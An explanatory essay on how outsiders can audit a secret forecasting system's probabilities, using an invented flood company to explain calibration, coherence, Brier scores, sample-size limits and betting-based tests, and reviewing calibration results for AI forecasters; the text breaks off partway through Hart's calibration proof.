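# What Outsiders Can Check About a Proprietary System's Probabilities

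## Published probabilities and the four things one might check

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. For example, it might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 2% chance that a borrower defaults within the year. Many such forecasts come from systems whose owners keep the workings private, including flood models, credit models and AI systems that answer questions about future events. Customers see the event, the date and the probability, but not the model, the data or any adjustments made by hand.

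A current example is First Street, a climate-risk firm that uses computer models to estimate the danger to individual American homes from flood, fire, wind and heat, now and decades ahead, and scores it from 1 to 10. According to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026), property sites including Zillow and Redfin began carrying the scores after 2020, and insurers also use the firm's data. Nebraska sued First Street in August 2026 and Florida followed in October. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that buyers rely on predictions whose underlying data the firm either withholds as proprietary or puts behind a paywall. It also accuses First Street of hiding the limits of its models, though the state says it is not asking for absolute accuracy. When Bloomberg News compared the firm's 2020 flood estimates for Los Angeles with an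 academic team's, the two overlapped only a quarter of the time. That gives buyers reason to be wary of both, but it does not show which is more accurate.

Seeing whether a house floods tells us almost nothing about whether the forecast probability was right. A 30% chance of flooding is consistent with either outcome. Davis (2014), in *Verification of internal risk measure estimates*, makes the same point about a bank that states a full probability distribution for next week's return on a stock index. The actual return contradicts the distribution only if it falls where the distribution puts no probability at all, which in practice never happens. The returns of later weeks help very little because they come from different distributions. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, argues that no observation can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for one particular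 event. If a flood happens on a day when the forecast chance was 0.1%, how much it should count against the forecaster depends on how many other days with a 0.1% forecast passed without a flood.

### An invented flood company

The example from here on is an invented company that sells daily flood probabilities for 50 towns and keeps its model secret. Every morning it publishes the chance that each town will flood the next day, which makes 18,250 forecasts a year. Subscribers also get early forecasts for the four days after that, and probabilities for some combinations of towns. A town counts as flooded if the gauge on its bridge passes a fixed mark, which anyone can see. Two of the towns, Alder and Birch, lie on the same river, with Alder upstream.

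A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the example that, of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% should happen in the long run. If the flood company stated 30% on 1,000 occasions, about 300 floods should have followed, and a count of 120 would suggest poor calibration.

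A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution. If the company gives Alder a 30% chance of flooding tomorrow and Birch 20%, the chance that at least one of them floods must be between 30% and 50%, so publishing 60% would be incoherent. Someone who bought a one-dollar bet on each town at those prices and sold one on at least one flooding would gain at least ten cents whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and finding one requires no knowledge of the weather.

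Conditional structure is the way the probability of one event depends on another. An insurer with houses in both Alder and Birch wants to know the chance that both towns flood. The separate forecasts, 30% for Alder and 20% for Birch, only place that chance between 0 and 20%. If the company also forecast a 60% chance of flooding in Birch when Alder floods, the chance of both would be 18%.

Time consistency concerns successive probabilities for the same event, which should change as one forecaster's would on learning more. Suppose that on Monday the company gives Alder a 30% chance of flooding on Friday. By Thursday that probability could rise to 80% because of rain or drop to 5% because the rain didn't come, and neither change would be a fault. But if the forecaster expects on Monday that Tuesday's probability will average 40%, Monday's published probability should already be 40%.

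### What the auditor can see

How much of this an outsider can check depends on what the outsider holds, and four positions cover the cases that matter.

| Position | What the auditor has | What it might turn up at the flood company |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | The published numbers with their dates and questions | The 60% for "Alder or Birch", too high for its parts |
| Probabilities plus outcomes | The same numbers and what happened afterwards | 120 floods after 1,000 forecasts of 30% |
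| Query access | Permission to put new questions to the system and see its answers | A figure the company never published, such as the chance that both towns flood |
| Internal access | Weights, activations, code, training data, logs or staff | An employee who adjusts the numbers before release |

Anyone who reads the gauges can compare outcomes with the published probabilities without the company's help, as long as the forecasts define their events precisely. Query access and internal access require the company's consent. Having more access to the system does not always mean having outcomes too, since an auditor who gained query access yesterday may have thousands of answers but no outcomes.

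Writers on auditing AI companies usually start with query access, which they call black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes it from grey-box access, a limited view of internals such as log-probabilities (the scores a language model gives to possible next words), and white-box access, a full view of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and logs. Everything beyond black-box access counts as internal access in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that third parties often get only black-box access to the leading AI systems, and only at the developer's discretion. Readers of a published forecast have even less access, because the company chose the questions.

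### Refuting and verifying

One counterexample refutes a general claim, but verifying the claim requires checking every case. The flood company's claim to be calibrated covers next year's forecasts as well as last year's, and one good year doesn't guarantee another. Dawid takes this point from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that passing a test shows only that a theory has not failed yet.

Whether forecasts pass also depends on which test the auditor runs. Dawid imagines a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a coin that alternates between heads and tails. The forecasts match the overall frequency perfectly, but an auditor who looked only at tosses following a tail would find heads every time. *Bet on Features* (2026) presents a method for auditing black-box forecasters in which the auditor places imaginary bets against the forecasts. The auditor may use extra information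 to choose the bets. Audits with little information kept the promised false-alarm rate but could miss faults that only more information revealed. On store-sales forecasts from the model Chronos-2, the audit with more information detected miscalibration that an overall check had missed. Similarly, days to which the flood company gives a 30% chance of flooding might flood 30% of the time overall but half the time after heavy snow, and an auditor without snowfall data would pass those forecasts.

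Dawid concedes that a conclusive test of a probability model would typically need infinitely many observations. So in practice the auditor rejects the claim when the record would be very improbable if the claim were true, and accepts a small, stated risk of rejecting a true claim.

An outsider can fully verify some narrow claims. Anyone with the full record can calculate whether floods followed 31% of last year's 30% forecasts, and arithmetic can also show whether the particular probabilities published this morning are coherent. It is harder to draw conclusions from the record about the system that produced it, which matters because customers pay for that system's future forecasts.

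### The prequential principle

If a company objects that nobody can judge its probabilities without understanding its model, the best answer comes from the prequential approach to statistics, which Dawid set out in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Its central principle, which Dawid and Vovk make precise in *Prequential probability* (1999), is that any criterion of agreement between a forecaster and the world should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the strategy, if any, behind the forecasts.

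The principle rules out some natural-looking tests. An auditor cannot compare the year's floods with the probabilities that the company's model implied on 1 January for every later day, because those probabilities are not in the daily record and cannot be derived from it. Dawid and Vovk point out that two strategies can issue identical forecasts along the course that events actually took and still imply different January probabilities. For the same reason, an auditor cannot work out from the record what the company would have forecast had the river stayed low.

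Dawid and Vovk show that for many useful tests the auditor does not need the model to work out how surprising a given record is. If the forecasts are right, then over a long enough run the gap between outcomes and forecasts, scaled by a quantity computed from the forecasts themselves, follows the same bell curve whatever distribution the forecaster used. The days need not be independent. Dawid and Vovk call the requirement that a test's bell curve not depend on the forecaster's distribution the strong prequential principle. It makes an outside audit reasonable, because the auditor can say how often a sound forecaster would do as badly as this even if the company keeps its model secret.

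The theorem does not quite fit the flood company, because it concerns forecasts issued one after another, each made with the earlier outcomes known, and the company issues 50 at once. In the long run, average forecasts and average outcomes must still agree. But Alder and Birch tend to flood together, so the size of the gap that chance alone would produce depends on how strongly the model correlates flooding in different towns, which cannot be worked out from the 50 separate probabilities.

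In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle "rather vague" and more of a meta-principle, but adds that one cannot avoid it when only forecasts and outcomes are available. Weather forecasting was like that for a long time. Davis reproduces Dawid's chart of 2,820 rain forecasts that one Chicago forecaster made between 1972 and 1976, and the stated probabilities match the frequencies closely. People could see that the forecasts were good without inspecting the forecaster's reasoning, and outsiders are in much the same position with a secret model.

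The principle is hard to apply to some forecasts. Davis contrasts short-range weather forecasts, which can be checked within days, with the design of a flood barrier, where engineers combine physics and sparse data to estimate very rare events and never get a series of predictions to compare with results. The invented company's next-day numbers are like the weather forecasts. First Street's estimates for decades ahead are closer to the flood barrier case, and an outsider would have to wait a very long time to check them against outcomes.

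### The forecaster's distribution and the law of events

*One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of probability. Q is the forecaster's own probability distribution, which produces the published numbers, and P is the distribution that governs what really happens. Coherence concerns only Q. It means that the published numbers fit some single distribution, whether or not that distribution resembles P. If the flood company built its model before an upstream dam opened, its numbers for Alder, Birch and their combinations may be coherent and still all be too high.

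Calibration relates forecasts to outcomes, and it does not guarantee coherence. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) concludes from Dawid's prequential work that a good calibration record does not entail a coherent joint distribution behind the forecasts. Suppose the flood company gives Alder 30% and Birch 20% every morning, and gives "Alder or Birch" 60% on half the mornings and 20% on the rest. Both combined figures are impossible, because the chance that at least one floods must lie between 30% and 50%. Yet every published number can match its frequency exactly if Alder floods on 40% and Birch on 30% of the days when the combined forecast is 60%, and Alder on 20% and Birch on 10% of the other days.

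A company's sincere belief that its probabilities are well calibrated is a fact about Q, and it does not show an auditor that Q matches the outcomes. Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must give probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run, however bad its record so far. He considered this an embarrassment for the theory of coherence.

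Whether P exists is disputed. Dawid treats probability as a purely theoretical term with no direct counterpart in the physical world, whereas Lu refers throughout to a governing law. An auditor doesn't need to settle this, because the tests use only forecasts and outcomes. Lu's other warning is harder to ignore. Where people act on forecasts, calibration depends on both the forecasts and their surroundings. If Alder closes its flood gates whenever the company's number passes 50%, the town will rarely flood on those days, and the company's forecasts will look too pessimistic because they helped prevent floods.

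Lu also shows that forecasts can be right under P while the long-run frequency of the event never settles on any value. A past flood rate is therefore a poor test of a forecast where conditions are changing. The Nebraska Attorney General relies on past rates in part of the case against First Street, complaining that the firm's predictions run well above historical claims data. If a river's floods are becoming more frequent, even correct forecasts would run above that data. The complaint also alleges that real events have shown many of the projections to be far too high. Comparing the forecasts with the floods that followed could confirm this.

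## Calibration: comparing stated probabilities with what happened

To test the flood company's calibration, an auditor needs an exact definition. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value p that it states,

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions when it states a probability p, the event has probability p. Li and Yang (2026) point out in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* that calibration is a property of the whole population of questions and implies nothing about a particular one. The forecasts for Alder could therefore all be too low even if the forecaster is calibrated overall.

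Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram, which *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) traces to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. The auditor sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots one point for each bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Points below it mean the forecasts were too high, and points above it mean they were too low. Dawid's chart of the Chicago rain forecasts is a reliability diagram.

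To reduce the diagram to one number, auditors average the vertical gaps and weight each bin by its share of the forecasts:

binned calibration error = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |average forecast in bin b − frequency in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in the bin and N the total. Papers on machine learning call this the expected calibration error. Because it is an average over all forecasts, it can hide a bad fault in a small part of the record. Suppose 120 floods followed 1,000 forecasts of 30%, a gap of 18 percentage points, and the company's other 17,250 forecasts that year were perfect. The calibration error would be about 0.01, which looks excellent, although anyone who acted on a 30% forecast was badly misled.

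### The Brier score and its three parts

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose a company forecasts a 10% chance of flooding on each of 1,000 days, and floods occur on 100 of them. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't tell customers which days are more dangerous. To detect this problem, an auditor needs a score that also rewards distinguishing dangerous days from safe ones.

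The Brier score is the average of (p − Y)², so lower is better. If the true chance of a flood is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term does not depend on p, so the forecaster does best by stating q. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. In 1973 Murphy showed that, when the forecasts in each bin are identical, the score splits exactly into three parts:

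Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gap between each bin's forecast and its frequency. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gap between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency, and is high when the forecaster separates risky days from safe ones. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall frequency, and depends only on the events. The table applies the split to three invented forecasters who face the same 1,000 cases, 100 of which are floods.

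| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% for all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Calibrated and informative | 55% for 100 cases (55 floods), 5% for 900 (45 floods) | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Informative but too high | 75% for the same 100 cases, 5% for the same 900 | 0.004 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0715 |

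The forecaster who said 75% when the frequency was 55% is miscalibrated but still beats the perfectly calibrated base rate. A customer who has the record can also correct those forecasts by reading 75% as 55%. Customers of the base-rate company can't improve its forecasts this way, because the forecast is the same every day. A company that advertises only its calibration therefore doesn't tell customers whether its forecasts distinguish one day from another, which they can't correct for themselves.

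Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared AI models' stated probabilities with outcomes on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The models received only the question and could not search the web. On the later half of the questions, a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than the constant. The constant forecast has an advantage because nobody knows the overall frequency beforehand. The Claude models may also have had an advantage, because the later questions start on 30 June 2025, before the training cutoffs the paper lists for three of the four. Those three models' training data could have included some of the answers.

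### What chance does to the binned error

The binned error is never negative, and chance alone makes it positive. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 20 in each of ten bins. In a bin where the true chance is p, the observed frequency varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/20), which is about 0.11 in the bins next to 50%. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 of the standard deviation, or roughly 0.09 near the middle and 0.04 in the outermost bins. Averaged over the ten bins, it is about 0.07. An auditor who finds an error of 0.07 in a sample like this therefore can't conclude from it that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

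For N evenly spread forecasts in M bins, the chance level is roughly 0.31 × √(M/N). With ten bins it is about 0.03 for 1,000 forecasts and 0.007 for the flood company's 18,250, if they were independent. With 200 forecasts it would be 0.10 in twenty bins and 0.05 in five. A company could therefore lower its published calibration error by choosing wider bins, so the figure means little unless the company also publishes the number of forecasts and the bins. An auditor who has the forecasts can find the chance level by simulation, repeatedly drawing imaginary outcomes from the stated probabilities and calculating the binned error each time. The auditor can then see where the real error falls among the simulated ones.

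The same noise also inflates the resolution term. In the example with 200 forecasts, it adds about 0.008 to the calibration term and nearly as much to the resolution term, so a small record makes a forecaster look less calibrated and more informative than it is.

Binning can also hide real errors. Suppose that half the forecasts in the 10% to 20% bin are 11% and the other half are 19%. If floods follow the 11% forecasts 16% of the time and the 19% forecasts 14% of the time, the average forecast and the overall flood frequency are both 15%. The bin's gap is then zero, though every forecast in it is off by five points. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, list this cancellation among the known faults of binned error with a fixed number of bins.

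Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer forecasts in each, which raises the noise. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the usual compromise, in which the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of forecasts, N. The estimation error then shrinks at the rate N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many forecasts. This rate also requires the true frequency to change smoothly with the stated probability. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that without such an assumption, no finite number of forecasts is enough to estimate the exact calibration error. This is because a company may publish so many decimals that each value appears only once, and one outcome is not enough to estimate the true frequency for that value.

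Proper scores are much easier to estimate because they are averages that need no bins. Plaud and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate the Brier score even when the system hides its probabilities, if the auditor can ask once per question whether the hidden probability exceeds a randomly chosen threshold. Using these answers instead of the probabilities adds at most 1/(3N) to the variance of the estimate, where N is the number of questions. For 18,250 questions, that bound corresponds to a standard error of about 0.004, which is small enough to distinguish the base-rate forecaster in the table from the other two, but not to distinguish those two from each other.

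### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose the flood company states 10% on days when the true chance is 15%. An auditor needs about 315 independent forecasts of 10% to have an 80% chance of detecting this, using a test that wrongly flags a well-calibrated forecaster 5% of the time. The company may issue that many across 50 towns in a few months. But if each town gets a 10% forecast on one day in twenty, an auditor checking only Alder would wait about 17 years.

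Pooling the towns helps to the extent that the company makes the same kind of mistake everywhere. Li and Yang calculate how much it helps when a predictor is used on many questions with a few outcomes each. With 300 questions and 16 outcomes per question, estimating one question's true frequencies from its own data gives a squared error of order 0.16, which is too large to be useful. Estimating the pattern that the questions share from all the data gives a squared error of about 0.0035. Anything specific to one question still has to be estimated from that question's 16 outcomes.

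Forecasts of rare events are harder to check. If no flood follows 3,000 independent daily forecasts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average chance was below about 0.1%, because a chance of 0.1% would produce 3,000 days without a flood about 5% of the time. A company that stated 0.01% on all of those days has not shown that its number is right, since a chance of 0.05% would still produce the same record about 22% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 forecasts without a flood.

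All these figures assume independence, but Alder, Birch and their neighbours tend to flood together. If the forecast errors of any two towns on the same day have correlation c, then 50 towns provide as much information about the average error as 50/(1 + 49c) independent ones. With c = 0.2, the year's 18,250 forecasts provide about as much information as 1,690 independent ones. The separate probabilities do not reveal c, but the auditor can use the outcomes to account for the dependence between towns. For each day, the auditor calculates the average gap between forecast and outcome over all 50 towns, then uses the spread of those 365 daily gaps to measure chance variation, which already includes the effect of that dependence. The method works poorly in a year when two or three storms caused most of the floods, because the auditor then has, in effect, only two or three observations.

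### When a tiny change makes a large error

Under the exact definition of calibration, a very small change in forecasts can cause a large change in calibration error. If a flood is certain on half the days and impossible on the other half, a company that states 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. If it instead states 49.9% on the flood days and 50.1% on the dry days, its calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.5, because floods always follow the 49.9% forecasts and never follow the 50.1% forecasts. A company that rounds to whole percentages would publish the same record in both cases. The binned error also rises to about 0.5 if two bins meet at 50%, but stays at zero if one bin runs from 45% to 55%.

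In 2023 Błasiok and colleagues proposed a steadier measure, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example, the auditor could move every forecast back to 50%, an average change of 0.001, so the distance is at most 0.001.

An auditor can estimate a closely related quantity, smooth calibration error, from a reasonable number of forecasts. Gopalan and colleagues define it as the largest average of w(p) × (Y − p) over the record, where w(p) is a weight between −1 and 1 given to each stated probability p. The weights for two probabilities may differ by no more than the probabilities do. In the example, the weights at 49.9% and 50.1% can therefore differ by only 0.002, so the positive gaps on flood days nearly cancel the negative gaps on dry days, and the error is about 0.0005. Ordinary calibration error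 jumps because its weights have no such limit and can flip sign between neighbouring values.

Smooth calibration error is steadier, but it does not capture how the altered forecasts affect people who act at a fixed threshold. A customer who moves the car whenever the forecast is below 50% would always make the right choice, while one who moves it whenever the forecast is above 50% would lose the car at every flood. For such people, Gopalan and colleagues discuss a measure with weights that switch on and off over an interval of stated probabilities, which an auditor can also estimate from a limited record.

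### Testing while the record grows

The 315-forecast calculation assumes that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Real auditors check a growing record and are tempted to stop when the result looks bad. If an auditor runs an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points in the data, a well-calibrated forecaster will fail at least one of them about 14% of the time. With ten tests, the rate is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

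Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel published calibration tests in 2023 that avoid the problem, and they work by the kind of imaginary betting that *Bet on Features* uses. The auditor begins with one dollar. Before each outcome the auditor chooses a stake s, which may depend on anything already known, and the capital is then multiplied by

1 + s(Y − p).

The stake must be small enough that the capital cannot go below zero. If p is the right probability given what was known, the expected value of Y − p is zero, so the multiplier is 1 on average, whatever the stake. The capital is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the capital every morning, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of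 accusing a sound forecaster.

In the earlier example, the company states a 10% chance of a flood when the true chance is 15%. An auditor who suspects exactly that would choose stakes that multiply the capital by 1.5 after a flood and by about 0.944 after a dry day. The logarithm of the capital then rises by 0.0122 per forecast on average, and it needs to rise by 3.0 for the capital to reach 20. That takes about 245 forecasts in a typical run, though an unlucky run can take far longer. An auditor who guesses the wrong kind of error gains more slowly or loses money. Being able to stop at any time therefore adds only modestly to the number of forecasts needed if the auditor has a good idea of what is wrong.

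Betting can also handle the 50 simultaneous forecasts. The auditor divides the capital among the 50 towns each morning and adds up the results each evening. The day's multiplier is then an average of 50 numbers that each have expected value 1, so its expected value is 1 however strongly the towns depend on one another. Multiplying the same-day results for Alder and Birch would be wrong because the two towns flood together, and the product need not average 1. With averaging, the auditor doesn't need to know the correlation, but the capital grows more slowly than it would with 50 independent bets.

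### Outcomes in doubt

So far we have assumed that the gauge is always right. Suppose instead that it jams in one flood out of five and never reports a flood that did not happen. If the company's 30% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the record will show floods 24% of the time. The auditor will conclude that the company overstates the risk, and more data will make the auditor surer of this wrong answer. Hanada and Futami show that if a measurement reports an event with probability b when it happened and a when it did not, a true frequency of m appears in the record as a + (b − a)m. They prove that neither a larger sample nor a majority vote among several fallible observers removes the error in general.

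Suppose the auditor knows a, the chance that a non-event is recorded as an event, and b, the chance that an event is recorded. The auditor can then correct for these errors by replacing each recorded outcome A with (A − a)/(b − a). With a = 0 and b = 0.8, each recorded flood counts as 1.25 floods, so a recorded frequency of 24% becomes 30%. When the error rates are unknown, Hanada and Futami's method can recover them from two observers and two groups of cases with different true frequencies. Each observer must be right more often than chance, and their errors must be independent given the true outcome. Two gauges on the same bridge would fail this condition if the same debris jams both.

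Comparisons with insurance claims, like the one in Nebraska's complaint against First Street, have the same problem. Some floods lead to no claim because the owner was uninsured or did not file, so even correct flood forecasts will look too high to an auditor who counts only floods that led to claims.

Auditors can also discard questions whose outcomes nobody can establish. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) do this in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* for FABench, a set of 287 questions for testing AI forecasters. This is reasonable, but if the discarded questions mostly concern events that never clearly happened, events will be overrepresented among the remaining questions, and a calibrated forecaster's probabilities will appear too low.

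### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the earlier example, Alder closes its flood gates whenever the company's forecast passes 50%. Suppose that on certain days the town has a 60% chance of flooding if the gates stay open and a 12% chance if they are shut. Any forecast above 50% shuts the gates, so floods follow 12% of the time, and any other forecast leaves them open, so floods follow 60% of the time. No forecast the company can give on those days will match the flood rate that follows it. The reliability diagram will therefore show a fault that even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the river could not avoid.

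The company could instead state that its forecasts assume the gates stay open. Those forecasts would be more useful to the gate operator, but an auditor could check them only on days when the gates did stay open, which are the days with low forecasts. An auditor could check the high forecasts, which matter most, only if there were similar towns without gates.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds that existing evaluations do not yet establish whether AI forecasts change the outcomes they predict, in part because some evaluations use past events, which forecasts cannot affect. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail could affect whether it does, while a model's forecast of a football match is unlikely to affect the score.

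### How well calibrated AI forecasters are now

The best-known live test is ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet and compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The forecasting platform Metaculus also runs live contests. Its spring 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In the summer contest, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a difference that could easily be due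 to chance (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

These results measure accuracy, which combines calibration and resolution. A system could match the superforecasters' accuracy with worse calibration and better resolution, or the reverse, and the Forecasting Research Institute's report does not separate the two.

On questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets, entrants receive the market price, so a system could match the market's calibration by copying the price, without any forecasting ability. Such a system would also have scored better than most entrants. According to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post (Dominus, 2026), 442 entrants had scored worse than the market price by 11 August 2026, and none had beaten it after a correction for the 527 tests involved.

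The cleanest live evidence on calibration comes from the 2026 football World Cup. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI assistants search the web about a day before each of the 104 matches and give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They then used ten bins to calculate the calibration error for each assistant's most likely result. The error was 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.097 for Grok, 0.111 for GPT-5.5 and 0.116 for Claude Opus 4.8. All four were underconfident, since the results they rated most likely happened more often than their probabilities implied.

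Ding and colleagues conclude that calibration distinguishes the models where accuracy does not, but 104 matches are too few to support that. The most likely of three results always has a probability of at least a third, so the forecasts fall in at most seven of the ten bins. With the matches spread across those bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could show an error of up to about 0.09 by chance. Gemini's error is below that level, and Claude's is not far above it.

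The direction of the errors is better evidence. If every bin lies above the diagonal, the calibration error equals the favourites' success rate minus the average stated probability, and the standard error of that difference is just under 0.05. Claude's calibration error of 0.116 would then be about two and a half standard errors from zero. But the four assistants picked the same favourite in 92% of matches, so their results amount to roughly one test rather than four. Their forecasts also followed the betting market closely, and Ding and colleagues observe that the tournament had slightly fewer upsets than the odds implied. When the assistants back the same teams, the one that states the highest probabilities looks best calibrated in a tournament where favourites do well, and a few more upsets could have reversed the ranking.

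FABench has more questions and newer models, but it is not live. Wang and colleagues posed its 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let AI agents search only material from before that date. They could see the outcomes when they wrote some of the questions, and any replay of the past risks leaking later information. GPT-6 Astra had a calibration error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 0.110, although their accuracy was close. With 287 independent questions in ten bins, a calibrated forecaster would typically have an error of up to about 0.06 by chance, and rarely more than 0.09. Astra's figure is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, while Opus 5.5 was probably miscalibrated. The GPT models declined some questions, mostly political ones, so their figures cover only the questions they answered.

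Web search improved calibration for seven of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested. The exception, Qwen3.6-35B, became more accurate with search while its calibration error rose from 0.125 to 0.139, so better accuracy does not always bring better calibration. Similarly, in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an earlier live study, the leading models were better calibrated than the prediction market but had similar Brier scores, which suggests that the market was better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

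Studies have found miscalibration in opposite directions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and Li and colleagues summarise its result as systematic overconfidence on 300 questions, the opposite of the World Cup finding. The models, questions and access to information all differed, so each result may be right for its own setting.

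To check whether an AI forecaster's probabilities are within two or three points of the truth, a customer would need a much longer record than any of these. The ten-bin error expected from chance alone falls to 0.02 only with about 2,500 independent questions, nearly nine times as many as in FABench and more than twenty times the number of matches in the World Cup.

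## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

The flood company's faults so far have been honest mistakes, but a company that sells forecasts profits from passing an audit whether or not it understands floods. It could cheat by publishing only its successes, so suppose the auditor has the complete record and the company can choose only the probabilities. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that even then, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can produce forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

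Calibrated forecasts can be useless, as the base-rate forecaster's were. Suppose it rains every second day, the same pattern as Dawid's alternating coin. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, and Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare forecasters on this sequence.

| Forecaster | On dry days | On rainy days | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
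| Sees the pattern | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sees it, but is cautious | 10% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Sees it, but is very cautious | 25% | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Both cautious forecasters are miscalibrated, yet far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Saying 50% every day works here only because it rains on half the days, which an ignorant forecaster could not have known. No fixed rule works for all weather. A rainmaker who knows the forecaster's rule could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The frequency of rain would then be 100% after forecasts below 50% and 0% after the rest, so the calibration error would never drop below 0.5.

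The forecaster can still pass by choosing at random between two neighbouring probabilities, so that the rainmaker cannot tell which is coming. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) calls such procedures forecast hedging, and they need only past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 10% and, for each one, keeps a tally of the rainy days that followed it minus the number it implied. If it rained after seven of ten 30% forecasts and two of twenty 40% forecasts, the tallies are 7 − 3 = +4 and 2 − 8 = −6. The forecaster now says 30% with probability 0.6 and 40% with probability 0.4, weighting each value in proportion to the size of the other's tally.

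The sum of the squared tallies is 52. Rain would raise this sum by 0.9 on average, and a dry day would raise it by 0.6. If the forecaster had simply said 30%, rain would have raised it by 6.1. The rainmaker therefore can't raise the sum by much with either choice, and the tallies grow much more slowly than the number of days. The remaining error depends on how far apart the allowed forecasts are. If some tally is zero, the forecaster uses the forecast with that tally. Otherwise a suitable pair always exists, since the sign must change somewhere between 0%, whose tally can't be negative, and 100%, whose tally can't be positive.

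### Hart's proof

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game lasting T days. Each day the rainmaker decides whether it rains, and the forecaster picks one of N evenly spaced probabilities. Both know all the past weather and forecasts, but neither sees the other's choice for that day before choosing. The forecaster wants a low calibration error at the end, and the rainmaker may try to make it as high as possible.

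Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices in it. Each morning he then knows the true chance of rain and states the nearest allowed probability. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error. Chance also adds error, because after n forecasts of the same value the number of rainy days typically differs from the expected number by at most ½√n. The total error from chance is greatest when the forecaster uses all N values equally often, and even then it is at most ½√(N/T) on average. Once T reaches N³, that is at most 1/(2N), so the expected calibration error is at most 1/N.

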